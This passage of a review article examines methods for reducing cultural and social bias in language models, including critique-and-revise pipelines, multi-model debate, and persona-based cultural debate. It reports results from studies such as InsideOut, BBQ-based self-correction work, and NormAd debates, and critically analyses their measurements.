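These questions contain open insults to a named group, so the results concern explicit bias. Barnhart and colleagues found that training Llama 3 with ORPO strengthened the model's association of African American English with unfavourable traits.

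### Whose preferences a country label represents

Language models wrote the answers in Banerjee and colleagues' training data, which the paper describes as feedback from people of diverse cultures. Two Llama models wrote the safe answers and Mistral wrote the harmful ones. Where both answers were safe, GPT-4 chose between them. This method is probably good enough to teach a model not to insult Bengalis, for example, but it gives them no say in what the model learns to treat as insulting.

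ArabPref is somewhat closer to the people it describes. Gemini 2.5 Flash created its pairs from travel blogs, embassies' advice to travellers and an existing collection of cultural descriptions. Advice to visitors may describe what foreigners should avoid rather than what residents prefer. Forty annotators, 95% of them living in their native countries, checked all the test data, and annotators rejected 15% of the English candidates. Liang and colleagues don't say that all the training pairs were checked, so a similar share of those could be wrong.

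PRISM's preferences come from people in the countries concerned, but the conversations Oh and colleagues used are in English. Mexicans and Chileans who discuss politics with a chatbot in English are unlikely to be typical of their countries. Oh and colleagues also included any country with more than 20 respondents, so a few dozen people may represent a whole country.

A country label is still better than a broader one. *CultureLLM* used the average of Jordan and Iraq for Arabic culture, but ArabPref shows that norms differ widely between Arab countries. In ArabPref, the preferred behaviour on alcohol ranges from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, through drinking only in certain venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. Couples may hold hands in public in Lebanon and in Tunisian cities, but not in Egypt or Syria.

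People within a country also differ in their values, and the attributes that divide them vary between countries. In Luo and colleagues' analysis of the WVS, economic values varied most by sex in Australia and by urban or rural residence in India. Views on migration varied most by education in Australia and again by residence in India. A reward model for India averages over the differences between urban and rural people, just as a global one averages over the differences between India and Australia.

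Developers could drop labels and group raters by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does. They would still have to decide how many groups to look for, and the groups might have little to do with culture. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority preferred positive film reviews and the minority preferred short ones.

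## Pipelines in which one model criticises and another revises

Preference training needs access to a model's weights, and its developers have to decide in advance whose preferences to train on. A critique pipeline leaves the weights alone and corrects each answer after the model has drafted it:

1. A model drafts an answer.
2. A critic, which may be the same model with a different prompt, compares the draft with written criteria, such as not assuming anything the user didn't say.
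3. A model revises the draft in light of the criticism.
4. The critic checks the revision. The loop repeats until the critic has no more objections or the pipeline reaches a maximum number of rounds.

If a draft wedding plan suggests a tiered white cake and a champagne toast, the critic might object that the user never named a country, and the revised answer might include a question about where the wedding is. But each step can fail. The critic may make the same assumption as the draft and raise no objection, or it may object to a good answer, such as a menu with wine for a couple in Lyon. The revised answer may also keep the cake and champagne and only add that customs vary.

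### How often each step fails

*Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2025) measured these failures on 2,118 English questions from BBQ. The questions cover nine kinds of bias, including nationality and religion, and mostly reflect American stereotypes. The study used only questions whose accompanying text doesn't give the answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". The critic gave each draft up to three points, one each for reasoning coherently, considering all the relevant information, and relying only on the text. The loop stopped when a draft earned all three points or after three revisions.

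In one question, a Hindu and a Mormon tour a farm, and the model is asked who was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu. When asked to criticise its answer in the same conversation, it scored the answer 3 out of 3 and wrote that it avoided stereotypes. A second copy, in a separate conversation, scored the same answer 0 out of 3.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that the critic flagged, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, and the share of wrong, flagged answers that revision fixed.

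| Answering model | Critic | Wrong answers noticed | Objections that were justified | Fixed by revision | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | itself, same conversation | 18% | 43% | 75% | 45.4% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | second copy | 41% | 78% | 57% | 45.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 49% | 68% | 45.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | 91% | 94% | 88% | 45.4% | 92.6% |
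| GPT-4o-mini | itself, same conversation | 79% | 16% | 58% | 77.9% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | second copy | 85% | 40% | 73% | 77.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | 30% | 83% | 49% | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | 87% | 93% | 83% | 77.9% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | itself, same conversation | 55% | 77% | 89% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | second copy | 80% | 88% | 77% | 82.4% | 93.6% |
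| Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | 31% | 61% | 43% | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 33% | 66% | 82.4% | 94.1% |

Missed bias does the most damage, because the loop ends when the critic gives an answer full marks, and the answer is never revised. The share of wrong answers that one round can correct is roughly the share the critic notices multiplied by the share of those that are then fixed. When GPT-3.5 corrects itself, that is 0.18 × 0.75, or about 14%. With Llama 3 as the critic, it is 0.91 × 0.88, or about 80%. GPT-3.5 started with 54.6% of its answers wrong, so one round should bring its accuracy to about 53% with self-correction and 89% with Llama 3 as the critic. The measured figures, after up to three rounds, were 52.7% and 92.6%.

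Unjustified criticism did little harm in this test. Five in six of GPT-4o-mini's objections to its own answers targeted answers that were already right, yet its accuracy rose by 12 points. But the test is forgiving. It used only BBQ questions whose text doesn't settle the answer, so a critic that objected to every definite answer would make no mistakes. Such a critic would turn right answers into wrong ones on the BBQ questions the researchers left out, whose text does settle the answer.

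Revision failed to correct between 11% and 57% of the wrong answers the critic had objected to. Some of these revisions may have added a disclaimer and kept the same answer. The researchers scored only the option the model chose, so we can't tell from their figures how often this happened.

A much simpler remedy did nearly as well for the two stronger models. Adding to the prompt one sentence that asked for an unbiased answer, with no reasoning and no critic, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 91.1%, slightly above the 90.1% it reached by correcting itself. Combining that sentence with Llama 3's criticism gave the best result, 95.3%. The sentence helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its accuracy from 47.7% to 65.3%, still far below the 92.6% it reached with Llama 3 as its critic.

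### Several roles or several models

The agents in a pipeline can all be the same model. For example, a developer might prompt one copy of GPT-4o to write, another to criticise and a third to revise. All three have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge of Zambia and the same stereotypes. Separate roles can still help, because the critic has different instructions and hasn't just generated arguments for the answer. But only a different model can add knowledge that the first lacks or make different mistakes.

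Anantaprayoon and colleagues call any critic in a separate conversation "cross-model", even if it is a copy of the answering model. Their results still distinguish the effect of a separate conversation from that of a different model. For GPT-4o-mini, moving the criticism to a separate conversation raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing the copy with Llama 3 added another 1.3. For Llama 3, the separate conversation raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and replacing the copy with GPT-4o-mini added only 0.5. So for these two models, most of the benefit of a second critic came from the separate conversation.

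GPT-3.5 gained far more from having a different model as its critic, because both alternatives were much better critics. GPT-4o-mini did almost ten points worse with GPT-3.5 as its critic than when it criticised itself. A different model therefore helps only if it is also good at noticing the bias.

### InsideOut: interviews in ten cultures

The main test of such pipelines on culture measures implicit bias by the viewpoint a model adopts. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked models to play a journalist and write a full interview with a local person about their culture. The 4,000 prompts, 400 for each of ten countries, vary the person's name, age, sex and occupation. *InsideOut* tested GPT-4o and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek.

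OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the journalist in each script sounded like an outsider to the interviewee's culture, though it agreed only moderately with two human annotators. In scripts about the United States, the journalist typically took the culture for granted and asked about individual choices. In scripts about China or Pakistan, the journalist asked the interviewee to explain traditions and how they fit with modern life.

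The main measure is the gap between the share of outsider scripts for the United States and the average share for the other nine countries. For GPT-4o, the shares were:

| Country | Outsider scripts |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 6.5% |
| China | 42.2% |
| Pakistan | 46.9% |
| India | 50.9% |
| Mexico | 57.3% |
| Zambia | 59.8% |
| Russia | 61.5% |
| United Arab Emirates | 62.5% |
| Cuba | 70.2% |
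| Papua New Guinea | 72.5% |

The nine countries other than the United States average 58.2%, so the gap is 51.7 points (58.2 − 6.5). The other models' gaps ranged from 38.9 to 52.4 points.

Wan and colleagues first tried giving GPT-4o more knowledge by retrieving passages about the culture from Wikipedia or Reddit and adding them to the prompt, but this didn't make the scripts fairer. They concluded that the model lacked awareness of what a fair interview requires, so they had it write ten guidelines. These include asking open questions, not presenting customs as strange, and asking whether a practice varies by region.

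The simplest version puts the guidelines in the prompt. In the single-agent version, the model reflects on its draft and rewrites it. In the third version, one agent criticises the draft and another refines it. The table shows the gap in points on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Model | Original | Guidelines in prompt | One self-correcting agent | Critic and refiner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 36.9 | 12.7 | 21.5 |
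| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.8 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.4 | 33.4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 28.1 | 19.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 9.9 | 19.0 | 9.6 |
| Average reduction | – | 51.6% | 60.8% | 62.5% |

(GPT-4o's original gap should be 60.6 according to the country figures in the same study, but this would change the averages by less than one point.)

Using a separate critic and refiner improved the average reduction by only 1.7 percentage points over the single agent. It did worse than the single agent on GPT-4o and Llama and better on the other three models. With about 50 scripts per country, the American share is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, so even the larger differences between the two designs could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours the critic and refiner, whose first draft already followed fairness instructions. The guidelines alone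 achieved more than four-fifths of the average reduction. They beat the critic and refiner on Llama and the single agent on Qwen, although Wan and colleagues write that the pipelines consistently beat the guidelines.

The critic and the refiner appear to be the same model, because Wan and colleagues describe no separate critic and refer to one example as coming from a "hierarchical Qwen pipeline". The small difference therefore suggests that adding a second role helps little, but it does not show whether adding a second model would help.

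The gap also shrank in an unexpected way. These are GPT-4o's shares of outsider scripts, including those from a planning version in which an agent criticises and rewrites the script up to three times.

| Method | United States | Papua New Guinea | Average of the nine other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 80.9% | 60.6% |
| Guidelines in prompt | 48.8% | 100% | 85.7% |
| One self-correcting agent | 71.7% | 97.6% | 84.4% |
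| Critic and refiner | 65.9% | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| Planning | 80.4% | 97.8% | 92.9% |

After correction, the journalist in GPT-4o's scripts is an outsider in almost every country. No method made GPT-4o write about Papua New Guinea as it had originally written about the United States. GPT-4o treated the countries more evenly because its American scripts changed the most, but its scripts about the other countries also moved further towards the outsider's perspective that Wan and colleagues had set out to criticise.

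This follows from the guidelines, which tell the journalist to ask how the interviewee would explain a custom to someone unfamiliar with it. In one example, the planning version found that a script about Thanksgiving assumed too much shared knowledge and rewrote it twice, until the journalist asked what an unfamiliar reader should understand first. That question could suit a magazine with readers in many countries, but it would sound odd in an American local paper. An outsider's question can also be respectful, and the corrected scripts may be less exoticising than the originals. The measure can't show this, because it counts a polite request for an explanation the same as a remark about strange customs.

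In another example, the critic reviewed an interview script about Obon, a Japanese festival for the spirits of ancestors, and suggested asking whether people celebrate it in every region and how it has changed. The refiner copied these questions into the script word for word. A revision can therefore be shallow, addressing the critic's comments with stock questions that add no knowledge of Obon. The critic also objected to a question about the values that guide daily life "in your culture", although the guidelines recommend almost exactly that question.

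### Two models on the same answer

*A Multi-LLM Debiasing Framework* (Owens, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) pairs GPT-4 with either Llama 3 70B or GPT-3.5 to reduce social bias. In the centralised design, GPT-4 answers first, the other model gives its own answer with an explanation, and GPT-4 reconsiders. In the decentralised design, both models answer independently, read each other's answers and answer again. Both designs stop when the models agree. If they still disagree after three rounds, GPT-4's last answer stands.

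The test, BBQ-Hard, consists of the 5,305 ambiguous BBQ questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, covering nine kinds of bias. A score of 0 means no lean towards stereotypes, and 1 means a stereotyped answer every time.

| Set-up | Age | Nationality | Race | Religion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.217 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.196 |
| With Llama 3, centralised | 0.115 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.080 |
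| With Llama 3, decentralised | 0.132 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| With GPT-3.5, centralised | 0.162 | 0.060 | −0.002 | 0.188 |
| With GPT-3.5, decentralised | 0.159 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The decentralised design with Llama 3 reduced bias in all nine categories. But the baseline is GPT-4 answering once, so the study doesn't show how much GPT-4 would have improved by reconsidering on its own. The results with GPT-3.5 suggest that it would have improved somewhat, since bias fell in most categories even though GPT-3.5 had answered every one of these questions wrongly and so was an unusually poor source of advice. The choice of questions also makes it unfair to compare Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 as partners.

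Owens and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4 corrected a wrong first answer after reading Llama 3's. It corrected 98% of its wrong answers about gender and 91% about race, but only 66% about nationality and 35% about religion. The figure for religion is imprecise because it covers just 31 answers. Still, the rates were highest for gender and race, where developers have put most of their effort, which suggests that results in those areas may overstate what these pipelines can do for culture. The researchers don't report how often GPT-4 abandoned a right answer.

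### Committees, votes and chains

*Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 50 open models. A router based on Qwen2.5 32B is trained to predict which models would answer a given BBQ question neutrally, and the chosen models are combined in several ways. In a chain, each model sees the earlier answers and the last one gives the final answer. In a vote, the models answer separately and the majority wins. In a debate, they read one another's answers and revise their own until more than half agree. In a committee, one model collects the answers, drafts a proposal and presents it to the others. The table gives bias scores for three of the eight categories.

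| Arrangement | Nationality | Race | Religion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Chain of seven | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Vote of seven | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Debate among seven | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Committee of seven | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Chaining the models made bias worse, probably because later models copied earlier mistakes. Putting the least biased models last limited the increase. Du and colleagues write that voting did better than the single model in every category, but it did clearly worse on race. Debate worked best, but with five models it took about 27 times the computation of a single model.

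One of their experiments compares different models with copies of one model. Averaged over all eight categories, a debate among five different models scored 0.083 and a debate among five copies of the best-matched model scored 0.105 (lower is better). In debates of three, and in committees of three or five, different models and copies did about equally well. A debate among five models picked at random did worse, at 0.155. Choosing good models therefore mattered more than using different ones.

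The comparison with a single model is less reliable. According to the study, the models its router picks for questions about nationality answer neutrally 95.7% of the time. The bias score can't exceed the share of answers that aren't neutral, so a single chosen model should score at most about 0.04, not 0.18. In the study's scores for individual models, Qwen2.5 7B with a plain prompt had less bias than the committee of seven in every category except religion. Du and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Unless the tables are based on different questions, a developer could have done better with one small model and no pipeline.

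Three larger models were also asked to answer again without bias. Llama 3.3 70B then averaged 0.104, hardly worse than the committee's 0.095, and did better than the committee on nationality. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.199. In one example, a model assumes that a grandson is teaching his grandmother to use a phone. When asked to remove the bias, it reasons through the question again and reaches the same answer.

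### Discussion without a critic

Agents that discuss a task without checking for bias can become more biased. Borah and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, had agents divide up work in 111 scenarios, such as running a school computer lab. Each agent had only a name and a gender, and all the agents in a run used the same model. Their bias score runs from −1, when every assignment goes against gender stereotypes, to 1, when every assignment fits them. After two rounds of discussion, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.55 for GPT-4, from 0.53 to 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.51 to 0.52 for Mistral 7B.

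Borah and Mihalcea then added a step in which each agent criticised its own assignments before the discussion. In the prompt, they defined implicit bias and told the agent to give each kind of task to one man and one woman. Their "self-correction rate", the reduction in an agent's bias after this step, was 20 to 30% for GPT-4, 50 to 65% for GPT-3.5 and 60 to 65% for Mistral.

GPT-4's low rate may not reflect a failure to notice stereotypes, since it recognised biased assignments better than the other two untuned models. With self-criticism, its overall score fell below zero, meaning it had started giving the technical tasks to women and the organisational ones to men. The researchers don't explain how their rate treats such overcorrection. GPT-3.5 came closest to balance, with a score of 0.01, after they fine-tuned it on examples and included examples in the self-criticism prompt. These results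 come from 32 test scenarios about gender, written from a largely Western point of view, so they provide little evidence about other cultures.

### When a second model helps

Suppose the drafting model gives a biased answer to a share p of prompts, and the critic would miss the bias on a share q. If ρ is the correlation between the two failures, the share of prompts on which both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

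This follows from the definition of correlation for events that either happen or don't. If p and q are both 20%, and revision always works once the critic objects, the results are:

| Correlation between failures | Answers still biased | Biased drafts the critic misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 100% |

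A critic removes four-fifths of the bias if its failures are independent of the first model's, but none if it fails on exactly the same prompts. A weaker critic can therefore be the better choice if its failures are independent. If it misses bias on 40% of prompts, it would leave 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of responses biased, which is less than would remain with a critic that misses 20% but whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's.

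When a copy of the drafting model acts as critic, its errors aren't perfectly correlated with the drafter's, because recognising a stereotype with criteria to hand is easier than avoiding one while drafting. In experiments by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, second copies of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 caught 80 to 85% of wrong answers. When the two models criticised each other, they caught 84 to 87%. A different model therefore adds little if a copy already criticises well, at least for stereotypes that both models have learned to recognise.

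Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. These figures concern exam questions and forecasts, so they can't simply replace ρ in the formula, but they make independence an unrealistic assumption.

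Models' cultural defaults may overlap just as much. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* was able to place ten models on the cultural map, and all ten fell in its self-expressive half. Two of the five models in InsideOut come from Chinese companies, but they too wrote as insiders about the United States far more often than about China. Qwen2.5 wrote as an outsider in 9.2% of its scripts about the United States and 44.8% of those about China. A developer who added Qwen as a critic to bring in a Chinese insider's view would probably not get one.

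Combining answers from models that share a bias can also strengthen it. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), Abels and Lenaerts found that simply averaging several models' responses to news headlines could make bias worse, because the models were too alike. Giving more weight to the models that did best on similar headlines reduced bias and improved accuracy. Adding people's answers, which varied more than the models' did, reduced ethnic and gender bias further. Another way to vary the answers is to give each agent a different cultural role to argue from.

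## Debate among models that speak for different cultures

A debate can bring several cultures into one answer if it is held between different models, each with its own training, or between copies of one model playing people from different places. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tried the first approach in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*. They used all 21 possible pairs of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Two of the models were trained mainly on English text, three on English and either Korean or Chinese, and two on a wider range of languages.

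### Two models debate a question of etiquette

The pairs judged about 2,600 short NormAd stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model has to say whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable there. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "neither", which is right when the story neither follows nor breaks the relevant norm. The prompt states that norm and tells the model that it is always accurate. A debate has four steps:

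1. Each model answers on its own and briefly explains its answer.
2. Each reads the other's answer and comments on it.
3. Each reads both comments and gives a final answer.
4. If the final answers differ, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the whole debate and decides.

In a second version, each model chooses at step 2 whether to comment on the other model's answer or reflect on its own. The table shows accuracy averaged over all models or pairs of models. For the last column, the researchers divided the accuracy for each of eight groups of countries by the accuracy for the English-speaking group and averaged the results, so 1 would mean that the models are as accurate, on average, for the other groups as for the English-speaking one.

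| Method | Accuracy | Evenness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One small model, without the norm | 48.6% | 0.905 |
| One small model, with the norm | 66.9% | 0.960 |
| One small model, reflecting on its answer | 68.9% | 0.969 |
| Debate, disagreements settled at random | 71.8% | – |
| Debate, disagreements settled by Gemma 2 27B | 76.3% | 0.972 |
| Debate or reflection, settled by Gemma 2 27B | 75.6% | 0.958 |
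| Gemma 2 27B alone, with the norm | 79.2% | 0.964 |

Debate raised the small models' accuracy by about nine points, but roughly half of that gain came from the larger judge. Without the judge, exchanging comments with another model raised accuracy about three points more than reflecting alone did.

Ki and colleagues stress that debate lets small models match one about three times their size. In four of the 42 set-ups, the final accuracy exceeded the 79.2% that Gemma 2 27B achieved alone, and the best reached 80.4%. But every set-up used Gemma 2 27B as the judge that settled disagreements, and a developer who can run that model could use it alone. The researchers report that it took 1 hour 52 minutes to assess all the stories alone, while a debate took 3 hours 12 minutes plus 28 minutes for the judge, though the hardware may have differed.

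Some debating models came close to the larger model's accuracy without its help. SeaLLM, a model for Asian languages, rose from 68.1% to 79.5% accuracy after debating EXAONE, the least accurate of the seven models. EXAONE rose only from 63.5% to 64.9%. Defending an answer may therefore help even when the opponent is less accurate.

Debate raised the share of cases in which both models were right from 29.5% to 63.7%, but it also raised the share in which both were wrong from 14.5% to 17.5%. When two models settle on the same wrong answer, the case does not go to the judge.

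Stating the norm in the prompt raised accuracy by 18 points, and debate then added about half as much. The debating models only had to apply the norm they were given, although Ki and colleagues had hoped that models with different training would fill gaps in one another's knowledge. The researchers ran no debates without the norm, which a chatbot's users will rarely supply.

The norm also did more than debate to even out the results. For the African-Islamic group, accuracy was 0.824 of the English-speaking level without the norm, 0.937 with it and 0.952 after debate. The most even pair, Gemma 2 with the multilingual Aya 23, averaged 0.994 across all the groups, but the researchers picked it from 21 pairs after seeing the results. For the Confucian group, the paper's table shows that both models were right in 65.9% of cases, the second-highest share of any group, and both were wrong in 19.1%.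 In the text, however, the researchers give 19.1% as the share in which both were right and call it the lowest of any group.

Even so, these gains are better evidence than a similar improvement in a bias rating, because each story has a reference answer that doesn't depend on how neutral a reply sounds. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide based on interviews with members of each community and checked by community experts, religious leaders and researchers. A model that always gave the noncommittal answer, "neither", would be right 31% of the time, whereas a noncommittal reply can get full marks on a bias rating without anyone checking whether it is true or useful. The reference answers are still limited, because there are only 30 to 40 stories per country and each assumes that the whole country shares one norm.

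### Five personas on one model

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, used a single model and gave it five personas. They are an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a community health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each persona comes with an age, some details of daily life and a list of values. The method has three stages:

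1. The model answers the question five times, once as each persona, "according to your culture".
2. Each persona reads the other four answers and rewrites its own. The prompt tells it to look for common ground and "maximize overall agreement".
3. A final prompt merges the five rewritten answers into one.

One of the test items is "For breakfast, people usually eat ___." Asked directly, GPT-4o filled the blank with eggs, toast or cereal, which a judge model labelled as Western. In the debate, the personas first have to answer for the Netherlands, China, Kenya, Jordan and India, then bring their answers closer together, which favours whatever the five breakfasts share. GPT-4o's merged answer was "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side and enjoy a warm beverage".

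The full test has 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese, on food, festivals, manners, daily habits and traditions. None of them names a culture, so the test measures whether answers stay neutral. Several copies of GPT-4o, again with cultural personas, vote on whether each answer leans towards a culture. A tie between "no bias" and a culture counts as unbiased. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unbiased. In the ordinary debate, the copies of the model have no cultural roles.

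| Model | Language | Direct answer | Ordinary debate | Cultural debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | English | 69% | 59% | 86% |
| Mistral Large | English | 62% | 40% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 81% | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 77% | 47% | 83% |
| Mistral Large | Chinese | 60% | 34% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 73% | 58% | 75% |

The English gains are too large to be due to chance. The Chinese gains are between two and nine answers in a hundred, and chance could explain any one of them, although all three are in the same direction. Tan and colleagues ran each test only once, to save money. The size of the gain also depends on which model judges, since individual judge models disagreed widely about the same answers.

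### Why ordinary debate did worse than no debate

Ordinary debate lowered the score for every model in both languages. Borah and Mihalcea's agents also became more biased as they discussed who should do what. Okawa (2026) offers an explanation in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. In one experiment, copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose shares for a portfolio, read one another's choices and revised their own. At low temperatures, a tilt towards American companies in the first round became a consensus within one or two more rounds. At higher temperatures, the group was more robust to its initial bias.

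Okawa adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Suppose that each agent chooses between a Western answer and another one, and let m be the share choosing the Western answer minus the share choosing the other. Leaving out random noise, the value in the next round is

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{c\,m_t + b}{T}\right)$$

where b is the lean each agent has by itself, c is how strongly the agents follow one another and T is the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If b is 0.1 and T is 1, then 55% of agents choose the Western answer before any discussion. With weak conformity (c = 0.5), discussion raises this to about 60%, where it stays. With strong conformity (c = 2), it passes 90% after three rounds and settles at 98%. The behaviour changes at around c/T = 1, above which even a slight lean can take over the group.

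Mixing agents with different leans weakens the effect. Debates between GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 ended in weaker consensus than debates between three copies of one of them. In the equation, cultural personas would have the same effect by giving copies of one model different values of b. Conformity is a less certain explanation for GPT-4o's results. When Okawa estimated conformity from debates about gendered job assignments, the values for the GPT models were below zero, meaning that these models tended to move away from the majority.

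### Which parts of the cultural debate matter

Tan and colleagues removed or changed one part of their method at a time and retested it on the English questions, with a single Qwen model as judge.

| Version | Rated unbiased |
| --- | --- |
| Five personas, two rounds, common-ground instruction | 80% |
| No personas | 59% |
| No common-ground instruction | 61% |
| One agent | 60% |
| Three agents | 70% |
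| One round | 53% |
| Three rounds | 64% |

The 80% matches the main result for Qwen3-8B under the same judge, which rated 63% of that model's direct answers as unbiased. If these tests used Qwen3-8B, removing the personas, the instruction or the second round made the method slightly worse than asking the model once.

The personas and the instruction seem to depend on each other. Agents without personas share the model's default, so they are likely to agree on eggs and toast again. Personas without a second round produce five local answers, and a summary can still favour one place. With both, the local details conflict and the agents have instructions to drop them.

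The fall to 64% with a third round is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that too much revision removes cultural nuance, but an answer with less nuance should look more neutral to the judge. Perhaps the agents settled on one culture's answer once they had no differences left to reconcile. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) found that agents built on Llama 3.2 3B drift towards agreement without being asked to, and agree more after seven rounds than after three. Extra rounds didn't help in Ki and colleagues' study either, where the pair tested for up to five rounds was most accurate after one.

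### Asking in Chinese or Arabic

Tan and colleagues also asked whether a user could avoid Western defaults just by writing in Chinese. The table shows how GPT-4o, as the only judge, classified its own answers.

| Answer | No lean | Western | East Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, English | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Direct, Chinese | 53% | 8% | 38% |
| Cultural debate, English | 94% | 6% | 0% |
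| Cultural debate, Chinese | 74% | 5% | 20% |

Switching the prompts to Chinese replaced most of the Western answers with East Asian ones, so total bias hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the language of the prompt changes which culture the bias favors but doesn't remove the bias. That is right if the aim is neutrality, but removing East Asian details, such as a typical breakfast, may make the answer worse when the aim is to match a user who writes in Chinese.

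The Arabic test raises the same problem. It used 378 prompts from the Arabic collection CAMeL, chosen because they don't require an Arab answer. With GPT-5 as judge, cultural debate raised the share of unbiased answers from 86.5% to 96.8%. Western answers fell from 17 to 5 and Middle Eastern ones from 33 to 5, so most of the answers the debate removed reflected Arabic speakers' own local culture.

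The language of a prompt seems to have a clearer effect on what a model treats as an ordinary meal or festival than on the values it expresses. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, did find an effect on values: GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, put more weight on relationships and context when answering in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to repeat this with eight models and more questions, and found that the language made little difference. Their result is not conclusive, because they had to write their own questions (the originals weren't public) and, in one experiment, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which may have left little for the language to change.

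The direction of the effect of prompt language is also inconsistent. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared American and Chinese models on 18 measures from cross-cultural psychology. Switching the language reproduced the human pattern on eight measures, contradicted it on seven and had no significant effect on three. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, which kept the user's country the same, writing in the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, but did not significantly change GPT-5.4's. According to *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 respond to the language of the prompt, but GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models stay close to American survey answers even when prompted in Chinese.

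### Who speaks for a continent

In the cultural debate, one health worker in Nairobi represents all of Africa and one student from Guangzhou represents East Asia. No persona comes from Latin America, eastern Europe or South-East Asia. Tan and colleagues write that neglected dishes such as mansaf and ugali "emerge naturally" in the debate. But one persona lives in Jordan, where mansaf is the national dish, and another lives in Kenya, where ugali is a staple. Personas from Cairo and Lagos would probably have named other dishes, so the choice of the five personas largely determines which foods can come up.

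The descriptions are also stereotyped. The Amsterdam planner's values include freedom and rational analysis, the Guangzhou student's include filial piety and saving face, and the Chennai engineer's include karma and respect for hierarchy. A prompt like this may strengthen a stereotype the model already has, such as that of Japan as group-minded. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) told eight models to answer for particular countries. Seven moved closer to the expected culture, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China. A rough persona may be enough to vary a model's answers about breakfast, but it is a poor source for what East Asians think about marriage.

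Agents given national personas may not keep their opinions during a debate. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five GPT-3.5 agents, each assigned a nationality, debate questions about international relations. They asked each agent for its opinion in private before and after the debate. Among agents that initially disagreed with the other four, 46% changed their answer, and 88% of those adopted the group's answer. In groups that initially agreed, 15% of agents changed their answer. The first speaker had an outsized influence on the result, and in collaborative discussions an agent claimed the wrong nationality about once in every 200 messages.

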